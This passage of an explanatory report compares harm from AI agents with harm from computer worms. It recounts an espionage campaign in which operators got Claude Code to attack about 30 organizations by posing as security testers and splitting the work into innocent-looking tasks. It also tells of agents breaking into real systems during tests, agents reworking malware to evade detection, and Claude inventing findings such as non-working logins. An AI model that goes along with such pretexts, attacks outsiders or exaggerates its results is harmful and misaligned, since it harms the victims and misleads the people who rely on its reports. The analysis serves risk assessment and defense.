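The ranges overlap, so the ranking is less certain than it would seem from the largest figures. If the low estimates are right, Code Red cost more than either of the 2017 worms. But people who want to do damage can choose a payload with lasting effects. A worm that only overloads machines stops doing harm when it stops running, while victims of NotPetya or WannaCry still had to rebuild computers and replace lost files.

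### Deliberate attacks run with AI agents

Malicious operators already use AI agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

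The operators got Claude to cooperate by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defenses. Anthropic's misconfigured tests gave Claude much the same false impression the next year, and in both cases it attacked real organizations.

Claude's unreliability limited the damage. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Attackers may avoid such errors just by switching to a newer model.

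According to Anthropic, every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working with AI agents by September 2026. One group of suspected criminals broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A suspected Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products recognized its malware and rebuild the malware until the products no longer recognized it. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

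These operations affected more people and organizations than the accidental break-ins of 2026 are known to have affected. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. Some of the attackers would have succeeded without AI. The fair measure of harm from AI misuse is the damage that AI added, which is harder to establish than the number of victims.

### How experts divide the risks

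The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and effects on society as a whole. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The report has no separate category for careless release, which can turn either kind of malfunction into harm by giving a faulty agent access to other people's systems.

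The experts concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. The break-ins of 2026 do not contradict that conclusion, since the operators could still shut down the agents. The experts also warned that agents are riskier than chatbots because an agent can do harm before a person has a chance to intervene, as happened in 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor use different categories: accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They think preventing accidents is mainly the job of the companies that build and deploy AI, with regulation where market incentives fall short. They doubt that training a model to refuse harmful requests can prevent misuse, because the model often lacks the context to recognize harm. An email written for a fraud can look just like one written for an advertising campaign. They therefore want defenses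 at the point of attack, such as email filters and better-secured computers. The espionage campaign supports their doubt about refusals, since its operators split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate.

"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, defines a system as misaligned when it works as designed or commanded, but the design or command did not match what people wanted. The paper counts an agent escaping and copying itself as misalignment, not an accident. It calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk it discusses, because organizations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

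The incidents of 2026 partly support this argument. The agents misbehaved during tests, which their operators then stopped. But the argument depends on testing being fairly harmless, and these tests gave agents access to real companies. A test of hacking ability is itself dangerous if the isolation fails.

Others reject Narayanan and Kapoor's whole approach. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* suggests that their view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which might explain its popularity but is not evidence that the view is wrong. Experts disagree just as widely about loss of control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time.

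The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists misuse and crime among the most pressing current risks, along with false information and failures of critical systems. It treats loss of control and self-replication as possible catastrophes with poorly understood triggers. This ranking agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what matters now, but it doesn't imply that the other risks can wait. The report recommends testing dangerous models before release and having a way to shut them down.

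### What incident counts can show

Accidental harm seems to be more common than intentional harm in the best-known public count. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, had 988 incidents sorted by intent. Of these, 560 (57 percent) were unintentional, 416 (42 percent) were intentional and 12 were unclear.

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of AI incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud and scams. The share caused by a lack of ability or robustness fell. Accidents can therefore be the majority of all recorded incidents even if most new incidents are deliberate, because the total includes many older accidents. The published data end in 2025, so they don't show whether the break-ins of 2026 changed the trend.

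Neither figure measures careless release of agents. "Unintentional" also covers a chatbot that gives wrong information, and "intentional" is broader than misuse. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists three kinds of intentional harm: misuse, attacks on AI systems, and systems designed to do harm. Only 283 incidents in the database come under malicious actors and misuse, so at least 133 of the 416 intentional ones fall into other categories.

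Only 22 incidents in the database, about 2 percent, are classed as happening before a system goes into use. Several of the 2026 agents' break-ins happened in that period, during tests of models that the public could not yet use.

How incidents enter the database also biases it. People submit reports voluntarily, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that most come from the news, which favors some events over others. An AI program then classifies the reports. MIT says the program agrees with human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other, but some of its classifications will still be wrong. Attackers hide what they do, and companies may not notice or disclose their own accidents, so an unknown number of each kind of incident is missing. This resembles the bias toward harmful errors in the record of worms.

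Official reporting could fill some of the gaps, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls some of the existing processes underdeveloped. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Reports of near misses, such as an agent reaching a stranger's server and stopping, would help show how common careless release is.

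Published counts allow only an incomplete comparison between misuse and accidents. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That is far more than any published count of accidental break-ins by agents, but it is a count of accounts rather than attacks, and many of the account holders may have achieved nothing.

Accidents may be more common than deliberate misuse across AI as a whole, although the trend makes even that doubtful. In hacking with AI agents, deliberate misuse has probably been more frequent so far and has almost certainly done more damage. Careless release is the more plausible danger for the most capable models before they go on sale, because their developers can run them with fewer restrictions than any customer can. Every known case involved both the model's behavior and something its operator failed to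 do, so harm from unintended goals cannot yet be separated from harm from careless release.

### How far the comparison with worms goes

Worms and AI agents both expose outsiders to a program that nobody has tested under the conditions it will meet, and both can fail in many places at once. One flaw in SQL Server made 75,000 hosts vulnerable to Slammer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on the same model may fail together, but adds that there is little evidence of this yet from systems in use.

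Many of the same defenses work whether an agent's operator is malicious, careless or unlucky. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech told Engadget that protection against AI worms will look much like existing security work, with patches, isolation and good passwords. He expects AI to make existing attacks cheaper rather than create new kinds. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each agent only the access it needs.

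The effectiveness of other measures depends on whether the harm comes from careless release or misuse. Banning accounts and filtering requests can hinder criminals, but they do nothing when a tester has turned the filters off. Better isolation of tests would have prevented several of the 2026 incidents, but it won't stop spies or extortionists because they won't adopt it. The relative likelihood of careless release and misuse therefore matters most for deciding where to spend money on prevention.

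The comparison is weakest on intent. Of the programs in the first table, only the Xerox PARC worm ran with the permission of the computers' owners. Every other author chose to enter strangers' computers, so those cases show how mistakes change the harm once somebody has decided to break in. They are weak evidence of how often people with lawful aims will cause a break-in by accident. Most operators of AI agents have lawful aims. They also have names, customers and assets that a court can reach, whereas nobody ever identified who wrote Slammer or the original Blaster. Agents also differ from worms because they look for another way when they meet an obstacle.

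Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can soundly estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no suitable set of past events to count. Worms do not provide one, since nobody knows how many failed unnoticed, and the agent incidents are too few and too varied. In its July search, Anthropic found that Claude had entered real systems in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. In the UK institute's exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. The second rate is higher partly because it includes failed attempts and partly because the exercise gave every agent internet access. Predicting how often agents will harm outsiders therefore requires knowing how their operators will set them up, which cannot be learned from past incidents.
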